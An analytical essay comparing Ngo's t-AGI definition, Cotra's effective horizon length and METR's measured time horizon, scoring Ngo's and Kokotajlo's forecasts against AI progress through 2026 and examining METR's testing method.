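The second point, which Steven Byrnes made in the discussion of *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, is that what an expert does in one second can depend on years of learning. The physicist Ed Witten can answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions built up over many years. A chess grandmaster who thinks for one second per move could easily beat GPT-4, or any other AI without extensive training in chess. Both are one-second tasks by the clock, but hardly anyone would expect a one-second AGI to match these experts. The problem arises for Ngo because he compares AI with experts, whereas Ng's rule used a typical person, who has no intuitions about string theory.

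Byrnes suggested that the person in the comparison should start out knowing only things that appear several times on the internet. He preferred another measure, adapted from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. Newport asks how many months it would take to train a bright recent graduate, with no specialised training in the field, to do a task. Byrnes replaced the graduate with a person who has read the entire internet.

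Ngo replied that without training, a graduate could already do many things that the AI of 2023 could not, such as playing a long video game to the end, summarising a whole book or spending a month planning an event. Byrnes's measure would rate all of these as easy. Ngo also thought the string theory example depended on unusual questions. Most human knowledge is on the internet, and he presumed GPT-4 had picked up many intuitions that nobody had written down.

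Byrnes answered that one could ask Witten to choose a question that no AI could answer. Being able to choose also matters outside the test, because scientists and entrepreneurs decide which areas to explore. Ngo responded that one could equally ask an AI for a question that no person could answer in one second, such as a complicated mathematics problem. Byrnes thought this would be cheating, because a person could solve the problem with more time. If GPT-4 could not answer the string theory question in five minutes, however, it probably could not do so in a thousand years. Ngo called this asymmetry "the whole point", because he was comparing what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

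The example of Witten doesn't refute Ngo's definition, because a system can lose on some tasks and still win on most. But experts outside physics and chess also make quick judgements. A mechanic may recognise a fault from the sound of an engine, and an experienced teacher may see at a glance that a pupil is confused. If we count many such judgements as separate tasks, the definition becomes much harder to satisfy at one second.

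Ngo's replies also suggest that he sometimes counts the time an expert spent learning. He would classify a month of original research as a one-month task, but he considers it unfair to test AI on specific questions that an expert spent that month studying. He does not count the years of medical school as part of an hour-long diagnosis. The difference seems to be that a whole profession shares medical knowledge, while the researcher's knowledge is specific to one project. Many cases fall in between, such as a lawyer who has followed the same client's affairs for ten years.

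### A month of research and a month of reading

Byrnes had once spent a month or two working out the principles of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end, he had a large set of concepts specific to the device. If someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the effects on performance and start suggesting remedies, even if nobody had raised the question before. He contrasted this with summarising a 10,000-page book, which might also take a person a month. He thought AI might soon be able to write the summary, if it could not already, but that the lidar research was "forever beyond" large language models and would need new kinds of algorithm.

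His reason was that a person doing original research builds new ideas on other new ideas, and comes to understand the subject in a way that no existing text could have taught. He thought that a language model could not reach this understanding by keeping notes, because it can do things with knowledge stored in its parameters that it cannot do with knowledge in its context window. For example, no text in GPT-2's context window would make it as capable as GPT-3.

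Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at the same time. He claimed only that it would master them closer together than one would expect without his framework. He also thought that the book summary was harder than Byrnes supposed. He expected AI to write a passable summary soon, because a slightly better summary is only slightly more useful. Beating the summary that a typical expert could write in a month would take much longer, because the expert would also explore the book's rich web of ideas.

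This reply follows from the definition, which requires AI to beat experts, not just finish the task. It makes the two examples more alike, but they still differ. A thousand readers could each summarise ten pages of the book, and one more could combine the results, probably with some loss of quality. The lidar research is harder to divide, because each idea depends on the ones before it. Duration alone does not capture this difference. *5 Hypotheses* notes that METR tries to exclude long tasks that divide as easily as the book summary from its tests, on the grounds that ten short mathematics problems do not add up to one long one.

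Ngo's claim that one-month tasks will arrive "closer" together is hard to test without a figure for how close. If AI typically mastered one-month tasks two years after one-day tasks, but the dates for different one-month tasks were spread over ten years, a forecaster would learn more from the kind of task than from its length.

Since Byrnes's prediction, AI systems have made original discoveries. Newman mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that by 2025 had found better ways to multiply matrices. A program can check such results, so AlphaEvolve is a weaker test of Byrnes's view than a month of open-ended engineering would be.

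People were still arguing in 2026 about whether notes can take the place of learning. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one participant argued that any system that can acquire new knowledge and skills is learning, even if it stores them in a database. Someone in the same discussion mentioned work by the company Sakana on instantly updating a language model from a document. If such methods work well for knowledge that a model has discovered itself, that knowledge would no longer have to stay in the context window, which would remove the limitation Byrnes had in mind.

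### Learning a profession

Another commenter disputed Ngo's claim that a one-year AGI could do basically everything, because becoming an expert takes longer than a year. The commenter's examples were learning higher mathematics from scratch, learning to program very well and becoming a surgeon. Dividing the work does not help, because if ten students each complete one year of a ten-year surgical training program, none of them can operate.

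For existing professions, developers can get around this by training a system on what surgeons and mathematicians have written. The commenter was more concerned about professions that do not exist yet, which have no such writing to train on. If AI could do every current job but could not learn new ones, people would still have a place in the economy, because new kinds of work would keep appearing.

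Ngo did not reply to this objection, but his list contains a partial answer. A one-month AGI has to outperform experts at becoming proficient in a new field within a month, and a system that learns that well might keep learning. Or it might stop improving after a year or two, perhaps because its notes had become too long to use. It would then outperform people with one year's training but not people with ten.

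The definition covers this case, because t can be ten years. The objection is to Ngo's choice of one year as the point beyond which time no longer matters. That choice assumes that longer work can be divided into parts, but a person's education is a long project that nobody else can take over halfway through.

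## Forecasts made with t-AGI and how they turned out

Ngo regarded the value of his framework as an empirical question and used it to make forecasts that people can now check. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (May 2023), he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs. He said the framework had helped him describe AI progress since about 2021, but warned of selection bias, since he would not have published the idea if he had changed his mind about it.

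### How fast t would grow

In the comments, Kokotajlo asked when AI systems would be able to pursue goals on the internet for several days about as coherently as a typical professional. Ngo gave what he called a "very haphazard" answer. He put AI at one second and a day at about 10,000 seconds, and guessed that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. On that basis, coherence over several days was six or seven years away. He said that more careful case studies could persuade him to double or halve the 1.5 years.

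Ten thousand seconds is less than three hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates METR's trend, counts a skilled worker's day as 8 hours, or 28,800 seconds. At Ngo's rate, t would grow from one second to 8 hours in 6.7 years, so his rounding makes little difference.

If t grows tenfold in 18 months, its doubling time is

$$18 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 5.4 \text{ months}$$

Two years later, Kwa and colleagues found that METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives the figure as 212 days. At that rate the horizon grows sixfold in 18 months, compared with Ngo's tenfold. His guess was somewhat fast, but METR's result is well within the range of 2.7 to 10.8 months that he allowed. (His other forecast was faster still. Going from one minute to one hour in two years takes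 a doubling about every four months.)

Two quantities can double at the same rate and still differ greatly in size. In METR's results, the time horizon at an 80 percent success rate doubles every 213 days, almost the same rate as the horizon at 50 percent. But Ord points out that AI takes about 14 months, or two doublings, to get from 50 to 80 percent on tasks of a given length, so the 80 percent horizon is about a quarter as long at any given time.

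Besides the difference in success rate, METR's horizon is based on whether an agent can complete software tasks, whereas Ngo's t is based on whether a system beats most experts at most cognitive tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4, a leading model when Ngo wrote his post, a horizon of 4 minutes. If GPT-4 was a one-second AGI, its METR horizon was 240 times as long as its t, and at Ngo's growth rate t would take about three and a half years to reach 4 minutes. If GPT-4 was nearly a one-minute AGI, that would take only about 11 months.

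This makes it hard to say whether one-hour AGI arrived on time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in 2025, so AI reached an hour on METR's software tasks about when Ngo expected. But results on software tasks alone can't show that a system beats experts at most one-hour tasks. Ngo's examples of one-hour tasks include running errands online, which depends on the sort of computer use that OSWorld tests. In mid-2025 the best systems still failed at more than half of OSWorld's short computer tasks.

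### Kokotajlo's forecast of acceleration

Kokotajlo expected t to grow slowly at first and then faster and faster. He posted a chart, with values in seconds, comparing his forecast with his reading of Ngo's.

| Year | Kokotajlo's forecast | Ngo's forecast, as Kokotajlo read it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 1 |
| 2024 | 15 | 5 |
| 2025 | 100 | 25 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 2027 | Infinite | 500 |

In Ngo's column, t grows four- or fivefold every year. The chart extends this column beyond 2027, to 10,000 seconds in 2029 and a million seconds, or about 12 days, in 2032. In Kokotajlo's column, t triples in the first year, grows almost sevenfold in the second and twentyfold in the third, so the doubling time falls from 7.6 months to 4.4 and then to 2.8. Kokotajlo started from a higher level than Ngo but with slower growth.

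He gave two reasons for the acceleration. First, once AI systems were very good at all tasks that take people 2,000 seconds (about half an hour), he expected them to generalise to much longer tasks with a little more scaling and tuning. Second, such systems could do part of the work of AI research. Research would then go faster, AI would reach 10,000-second tasks in less than a year, and those systems would speed up research even more.

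Another commenter asked what evidence in 2025 could distinguish Ngo's 25 seconds from Kokotajlo's 100. Kokotajlo replied that the two views would not diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late". He thought both of them would want to measure how fast t was growing, but that Ngo would assume that rate would continue for years, while he himself would watch for signs that AI was speeding up AI research.

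He later wrote in the same discussion that his forecast seemed to be holding up well. Horizon lengths had increased, and the trend was "plausibly superexponential", meaning the doubling time was getting shorter. Kwa and colleagues also thought the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

METR's later estimates fit this but do not establish it. Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten months after o3, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 110 minutes for o3, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, and if that was the true value, the doubling time was 6.5 months, hardly shorter than the long-run average. A 12-hour horizon also does not show that Kokotajlo's forecast of 2,000 seconds for 2026 was too low, because his numbers are for systems that can do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks of that length.

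There is some evidence against his second reason, at least up to the end of 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, reports that AI was speeding up AI research less than the group's scenario had predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. If METR's trend did steepen before 2026, more help from AI was probably not the main cause. It is too early to check the infinite t for 2027 in Kokotajlo's chart.

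### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo also listed tasks that he thought neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025, and some at which the best people would still be better. He expected most of them to take about two years, but allowed 2.75 years in case others judged success more strictly. Since he gave each prediction only a better than even chance, he should have expected some to fail.

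| Prediction | At the end of 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats anyone at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes | False | No new verdict |
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps | Depends on how successful the app must be | AI builds much larger programs |
| AI reviews papers better than most peer reviewers | Disputed | No new verdict |
| AI writes prize-winning stories and publishable books | Doubtful | Writing still a weakness in August |
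| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Only with a person directing | Four minutes from a short prompt not clearly achieved by August |
| People are still better at pursuing a plan over several days | True | Still true of some practical projects |
| People are still better at finding new theorems, but AI has proved at least one | True of the comparison; AI's first theorem disputed | AI settles famous open problems |

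Ngo's ten-minute prediction failed most clearly. It was about the worst case, so a single ordinary task that AI could not do would refute it. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, bet on the prediction in *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*. The organiser invited people to suggest tasks that AI could not do, and resolved the question to "no" on 17 January 2026. Traders had already put the probability of "yes" at only 14 percent the previous August. One trader had pointed out that 2024 models completed about half of a set of METR tasks that took people 4 to 15 minutes.

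A trader in Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks* thought the standard might be impossible to meet, because no AI could beat a person standing next to the US president at typing a best guess of where the president is now. The definition of t-AGI allows for losing at some tasks, so a ten-minute AGI could exist without fulfilling Ngo's ten-minute prediction.

The Manifold market *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* set a much stricter standard than Ngo's forecast about apps. It required the AI to write at least 99 percent of the code, and the app to have something like 100,000 users or 10,000 customers paying a dollar each. Traders gave this a 29 percent chance in early November 2025. Ngo had predicted only that AI would make whole apps, excluding the most complex ones, and most apps never reach 100,000 users. The low probability is therefore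 weak evidence against his forecast.

Some later evidence comes from Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which Cotra scored her own predictions for the year. By 13 August, sellers on the games platform Steam were advertising simple story games as almost entirely AI-made. She suspected that most of them had involved human revision beyond a one-paragraph prompt, but thought a good agent could probably make one from such a prompt alone.

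Traders were more confident about peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* stood at 73 percent in August 2025, and the organiser planned to settle it by asking Ngo. Those who expected AI to win thought human reviewers would be easy to outperform. The organiser looked through some reviews of rejected papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and estimated that more than 10 percent of the reviews made no substantial comment on the paper's content.

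A sceptic replied that much of the value of peer review comes from catching serious hidden flaws in a few papers. A bomb detector that always reports "no bomb" is right almost every time, but nobody would say it outperforms a human guard. Ngo compared AI with most reviewers, which favours the optimists, but he had also suggested testing whether AI helps people find a known flaw.

The newsletter Scalene reported that over half of 1,645 researchers in a survey published in December 2025 used AI tools for peer review. This shows that researchers find the tools convenient, but it doesn't show that the tools produce better reviews. Scalene also reported that the medical journal NEJM AI had by then developed a fast process that combines human and AI review.

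Ngo's prediction about books is harder to judge because "publishable" is vague. In Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI*, traders bet on whether such a book would become a New York Times bestseller before the end of 2025. The question resolved "no", but very few publishable books become bestsellers. Cotra's remarks in Planned Obsolescence are more useful evidence. In August 2026 she still considered AI agents' writing poor, and thought they might not be able to write a publishable paper about their own mathematical results by the end of the year. If she was right, they probably could not have written a good 50,000-word book in 2025.

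Whether AI could make a five-minute film depends on how much a person may contribute. The filmmaker Hooroo Jackson lists an AI-generated animated feature that premiered in November 2025, and Short of the Week describes a packed festival of AI films at New York's Lincoln Center. But when a person chooses and joins many short clips, much of the film's coherence comes from that person. Longer clips are difficult to generate, according to Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, because the software turns random noise into a picture over many passes, each of which takes computation, and the pictures in a video must also match one another.

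Cotra had predicted that during 2026, AI would turn one paragraph of instructions into a four-minute video with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot. By August, the best examples she could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She expected AI to manage it by the end of the year. If AI's ability to make a four-minute film was still in doubt eight months after Ngo's deadline, then his prediction was false when read as meaning that AI would make the whole film.

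Ngo expected the best people to remain better than AI, though much slower, at carrying out a plan over several days. This was true at the end of 2025 and still true for some projects in August 2026. Cotra found it unclear whether an AI agent could organise a birthday party for about 20 guests, although every part of the job seemed within reach. She considered a wedding with 100 guests far beyond it. AI systems could persist for a long time at other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after several months of play and about 112,000 steps, but unlike caterers and guests, the game waits for the player's next move.

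His other prediction was that AI would beat any human at writing effective plans for the real world. After readers objected, he explained that he meant on average over a wide range of cases, such as all the businesses that had ever hired the consultancy McKinsey. To test this properly, someone would have to carry out the rival plans and compare the results.

Finally, Ngo expected people to be better than AI at producing scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems, but thought AI would have proved at least one theorem. Traders in Manifold's *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* put the chance at 38 percent in April 2025. They disagreed about what counted as new. A neural network had already found a faster way to sort short lists, but some traders thought this was too small an advance. The draft rules also excluded results that a person had guided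 in any way, a condition Ngo had not set.

He was right that people would still be ahead at the deadline. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of other people's forecasts, marked as false one forecaster's estimate that an OpenAI model would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous math problem with a million-dollar prize) in 2025. OpenAI expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026. Most forecasts in the review overestimated progress, though people who publish bold short-term forecasts are more likely than others to expect rapid progress.

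### Decades of mathematics in 2026

In May 2026, less than five months after Ngo's deadline, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October, and that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

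The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several programs. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

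Such a proof is hard to place on Ngo's scale because nobody can time how long a person needs for a task that no person has completed. But Ngo's definition only requires a comparison with experts who have time t, and most mathematicians would fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis even in a forty-year career. A system that can prove it therefore beats most experts at this task for any t up to a working lifetime.

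The 2026 proofs don't make the system a forty-year AGI, or even a one-month AGI, because a t-AGI has to outperform people at most tasks. AI is better than experts at proving theorems, as it is at chess, however long the experts take. If the system loses to people at most of the things they can do in a month, its t is still less than a month. The proofs are consistent with Ngo's definition, but they show that a single value of t gives little information about what a system can do.

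They are harder to reconcile with his expectation that AI would master tasks of similar length at dates closer together than one would otherwise expect. By the summer of 2026, AI had settled a question that had been open for 80 years but was far from being able to organise a wedding, which people with no special training do in their spare time. Anyone who had used t to predict the order would have expected AI to be able to organise a wedding before it settled the question.

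The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about AI alone than the headlines suggest. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it extensively, and thinks current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. In his announcement, quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge describes steering the work towards a combination of two quite different ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and says Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. Ngo's definition concerns what a system can do, but some of the credit for this proof belongs to a person with years of relevant learning. The unit distance result is a better test in this respect.

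Alpöge's account also bears on Byrnes's claim that original research is "forever beyond" language models. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and Claude at least helped to supply one. How strongly this counts against Byrnes's claim depends on which ideas were Claude's, and mathematicians have only begun to study the proof.

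AI researchers may have attempted many open problems and reported the ones that happened to be easy for AI, which would explain the order of events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, considered this a reasonable suspicion about the earlier results. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that it does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

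Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything "you can definitely test". Testability seems a better explanation than the length of the task. Lean can reject a system's failed proofs, but nobody can hold the same wedding repeatedly to find out which caterer is reliable. If ease of checking matters this much, a forecaster would do better to estimate t separately for tasks that a program can check and tasks that need human judgement.

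*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version of AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that the purpose of mathematics is to answer the question "why?", which this proof does not do. AI established that the hypothesis is true before the experts did, but mathematicians are still working on explaining why it is true.

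## How the measured time horizon differs from both ideas

Ngo's predictions were hard to score because people had to decide afterwards what counted as a publishable book or a scientific breakthrough. METR chose its tasks in advance, hired people to do them, and used a program to score AI agents on the same tasks. Other researchers can check the resulting number, but it is neither Ngo's t nor Cotra's effective horizon length.

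### METR's method

For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

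The human testers were professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task is two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

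Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's predicted chance of success at a task that takes people time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which the chance is 50 percent. For OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, $h$ was about 110 minutes.

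Horizons at an 80 percent success rate were 4 to 6 times shorter than at 50 percent. Assuming a factor of five, the odds of success quadruple each time the task becomes five times shorter. An agent with o3's horizon would have even odds at 110 minutes, four to one at 22 minutes, and sixteen to one at a little over 4 minutes. To succeed 99 percent of the time, it would need tasks of about half a minute. That last figure is an extrapolation, because METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates.

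The curve assumes that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. An agent therefore needed much less improvement to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

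### From 110 minutes to a working week

In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. These soon became too easy for AI as well. In March, Cotra reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take over eight hours. In May, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

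In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase every year, whereas Ngo had guessed a tenfold increase every year and a half.

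The update also included more open-ended work, and AI did much worse at it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not find any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to work that a program can check, and is weak evidence about work that takes judgement.

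### Three quantities side by side

| | Effective horizon length (Cotra) | t-AGI (Ngo) | Time horizon (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is timed | The experience a model needs before feedback shows whether a change helped | The time experts get for each task | The time people take to finish a task |
| Training or finished system | Training | Finished system | Finished system |
| Which tasks | Whatever developers train the model on | All cognitive tasks | A fixed set, mostly software |
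| Which humans | None; a human second is only the unit | Experts at each task | Skilled professionals new to the project |
| What counts as success | A detectable improvement in the model | Beating most experts at most tasks | Reaching a set score, usually with a 50 percent chance |
| Can anyone observe it? | Roughly, for a past training run; not for a transformative model that nobody has trained | Only with an agreed list of tasks and a way to judge them | Yes, if the tasks are hard enough |

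Cotra's horizon is also an input to her forecast. A forecaster chooses a horizon length and uses her formula to work out how much compute training would take. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) instead treats METR's horizon as a result of compute. It classes the horizon among the measures that grow as a power of training compute and have no upper limit.

In Cotra's formula, making each data point ten times longer multiplies the compute required by ten. METR's horizon can grow tenfold without any change in the length of the data points, for example because developers train a larger model on more text. The two relationships would still look identical if METR's horizon happened to grow in direct proportion to compute, because a horizon ten times longer would then also take ten times as much compute.

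### Half the tasks and most experts

A 50 percent success rate is a higher standard than it sounds, because it is similar to how a person would do under a time limit. Suppose skilled programmers take an hour on average to fix a certain kind of fault, with some finishing in half an hour and others needing two hours. If we stop everyone after an hour, roughly half will have finished. An AI agent that fixes half of these faults therefore does about as well as a programmer who has one hour for each.

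Ngo's definition is still much stricter, because the agent has to outperform the experts, whereas in most of METR's tasks it only has to reach a set score. The seven tasks in METR's RE-Bench collection, each eight hours long, come closest to Ngo's comparison, because METR set their pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

An agent also has to win at more than half of all cognitive tasks, and METR tests only a small part of them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in other areas but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A model might therefore have a horizon of days in programming and minutes in some other job.

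Even among software tasks of similar length, an agent's success rate can vary widely. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes was tested on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon reflects which tasks it has the skills to do at least as much as how long it can keep working.

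Results from ordinary work also suggest that the gap is large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, although the two models in the title led its overall index of AI capabilities. These tasks come from one organisation, and a model could fall short on them but still beat most experts at most other tasks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can already do a week of any expert's work.

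Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's 80 percent horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. The METR estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, one would expect the METR estimates to be longer, because Kwa and colleagues found that among tasks of equal length, AI did worse on the "messier" ones, such as those that change while the agent is working.

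### Whose hour?

How long a task takes depends on how well the person already knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of bugs in METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the code's maintainers did. At that rate, a bug that takes a maintainer half an hour could take a contractor between two and a half and nine hours.

AI agents did about as well as one would predict from the contractors' times, and worse than one would predict from the maintainers' times. This makes sense because an agent, like a contractor, starts without any knowledge of the project. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in that time. At the ratios above, a horizon of 110 minutes based on the contractors' times would be 6 to 22 minutes based on the maintainers' times.

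Ngo did not say how well his experts should know the project, but METR's choice to time contractors rather than maintainers fits his objection to testing AI on questions that an expert had just spent a month studying. A maintainer's familiarity with one set of code is much like that month of study. If Ngo's experts are contractors, METR uses roughly the right people for a test of t-AGI. An employer who wants to know whether AI can replace the maintainer needs to measure how long the maintainer takes instead.

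How long a very long task takes also depends on whether the person works alone. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a month-long software project often goes faster when a team divides the work. METR tries to leave out tasks that are easy to divide, but most large projects can be divided to some extent.

One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it. This would bring METR's metric closer to Ngo's (t,n)-AGI, which compares a system with n people working together for time t. If thirty people could finish in two days a task that takes one person a month, an AI that completes it may have shown only that it can do two-day tasks and coordinate them.

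### Why skilled people scored an hour and a half

METR allowed its human testers up to eight hours for each task, and their time horizon on METR's scale was about an hour and a half. By the logic of t-AGI, it should have been about eight hours. The testers' measured horizon was also shorter than o3's 110 minutes, but this does not mean that o3 was a better engineer than they were.

This follows from how METR ran the human tests. METR wanted to know how long each task takes someone who can do it, so it asked people to work as quickly as possible and used only their successful attempts to set the length. According to a review of the paper on the blog emptysqua.re, the payments rewarded speed or success, and attempts failed when people gave up, submitted wrong answers or reached the eight-hour limit. Someone paid this way who gets stuck has good reason to move on to another task, even if they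 could have solved the first one by the next morning.

These failures count when METR's curve is fitted to the testers themselves, although they don't affect the length of a task. The testers succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of under a minute, but in 286 of 558, or 51 percent, at the longer tasks. If success falls as tasks get longer, a curve through these results has to cross 50 percent in the middle of the range, well short of eight hours.

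Some of METR's testers ran out of time or patience, but a better-paid or more stubborn person might not have. Others may have lacked the knowledge for a particular task. GPT-5's results show that AI agents also lack the knowledge for some tasks, but agents don't abandon a task because another one pays better.

Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one tester finishes a task in 2 hours, another finishes in 3, and a third gives up after 6. METR would record a length of about 2.4 hours. If the third tester had finished just after 6 hours, the recorded length would have been about 3.3 hours. An agent that completes the task has therefore done something harder than METR's figure implies.

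In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would turn a horizon of 110 minutes into about 140 to 160. Differences in how fast people work create a larger uncertainty. If METR's testers were faster or slower than average by a typical amount, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so 110 minutes could be anywhere from 48 minutes to a little over four hours.

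The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger testers, which would affect the growth rate. Apart from that uncertainty, METR's figures are better evidence about how fast AI is improving than about how its abilities compare with those of a person given a certain number of hours.

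### One coding project under three definitions

Suppose a model trained mainly to predict the next word completes a coding project that takes a contractor eight hours. The three definitions give this model very different numbers.

On METR's scale, the project counts as one success at an eight-hour task. If the model succeeds at about half of such tasks, its time horizon is eight hours, whether it worked for twenty minutes or two days. A long run can even be a sign of failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

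To find the model's t, we would have to check whether its program is better than most of those written by experts who had a day. We would then have to repeat the comparison for diagnosing patients, negotiating deals, planning events and every other cognitive task on the list. If the model loses most of these comparisons, it is not a one-day AGI, and its t might be only a few minutes.

For Cotra's horizon, the project itself is irrelevant, because the model did it after training. We need to know how long the model's data points were. Imagine that it trained on 10 trillion words or pieces of words, at about 0.3 subjective seconds each, and then practised 100 million coding projects of eight subjective hours (28,800 seconds) each. The average is

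$$H = \frac{10^{13} \times 0.3 + 10^{8} \times 28{,}800}{10^{13} + 10^{8}} \approx 0.6 \text{ subjective seconds}$$

These numbers are invented, and 100 million day-long projects is a very generous allowance. The practice projects make up almost half of the model's total experience but only one in 100,000 of its data points, so the average stays below a second. The same model can therefore have a time horizon of eight hours, a t of a few minutes and an effective horizon length of 0.6 seconds at once.

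### Do METR's results rule out "seconds"?

In a 2026 retrospective published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used METR's results to rule out Cotra's "seconds" anchor. He treats the measured and effective horizons as the same thing, and says Cotra calculated how much compute AI would need for a "planning horizon" of seconds, weeks or years.

If the anchors were task lengths, he would be right. An AI limited to tasks of a few seconds would not transform the economy, and AI with much longer horizons has not done so yet. Anyone who expects transformative AI should therefore expect it to have a longer METR horizon than today's models. Alexander mentions the AI Futures Project's guess that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up its own development, but he warns that the equivalent number on METR's graph might be quite different.

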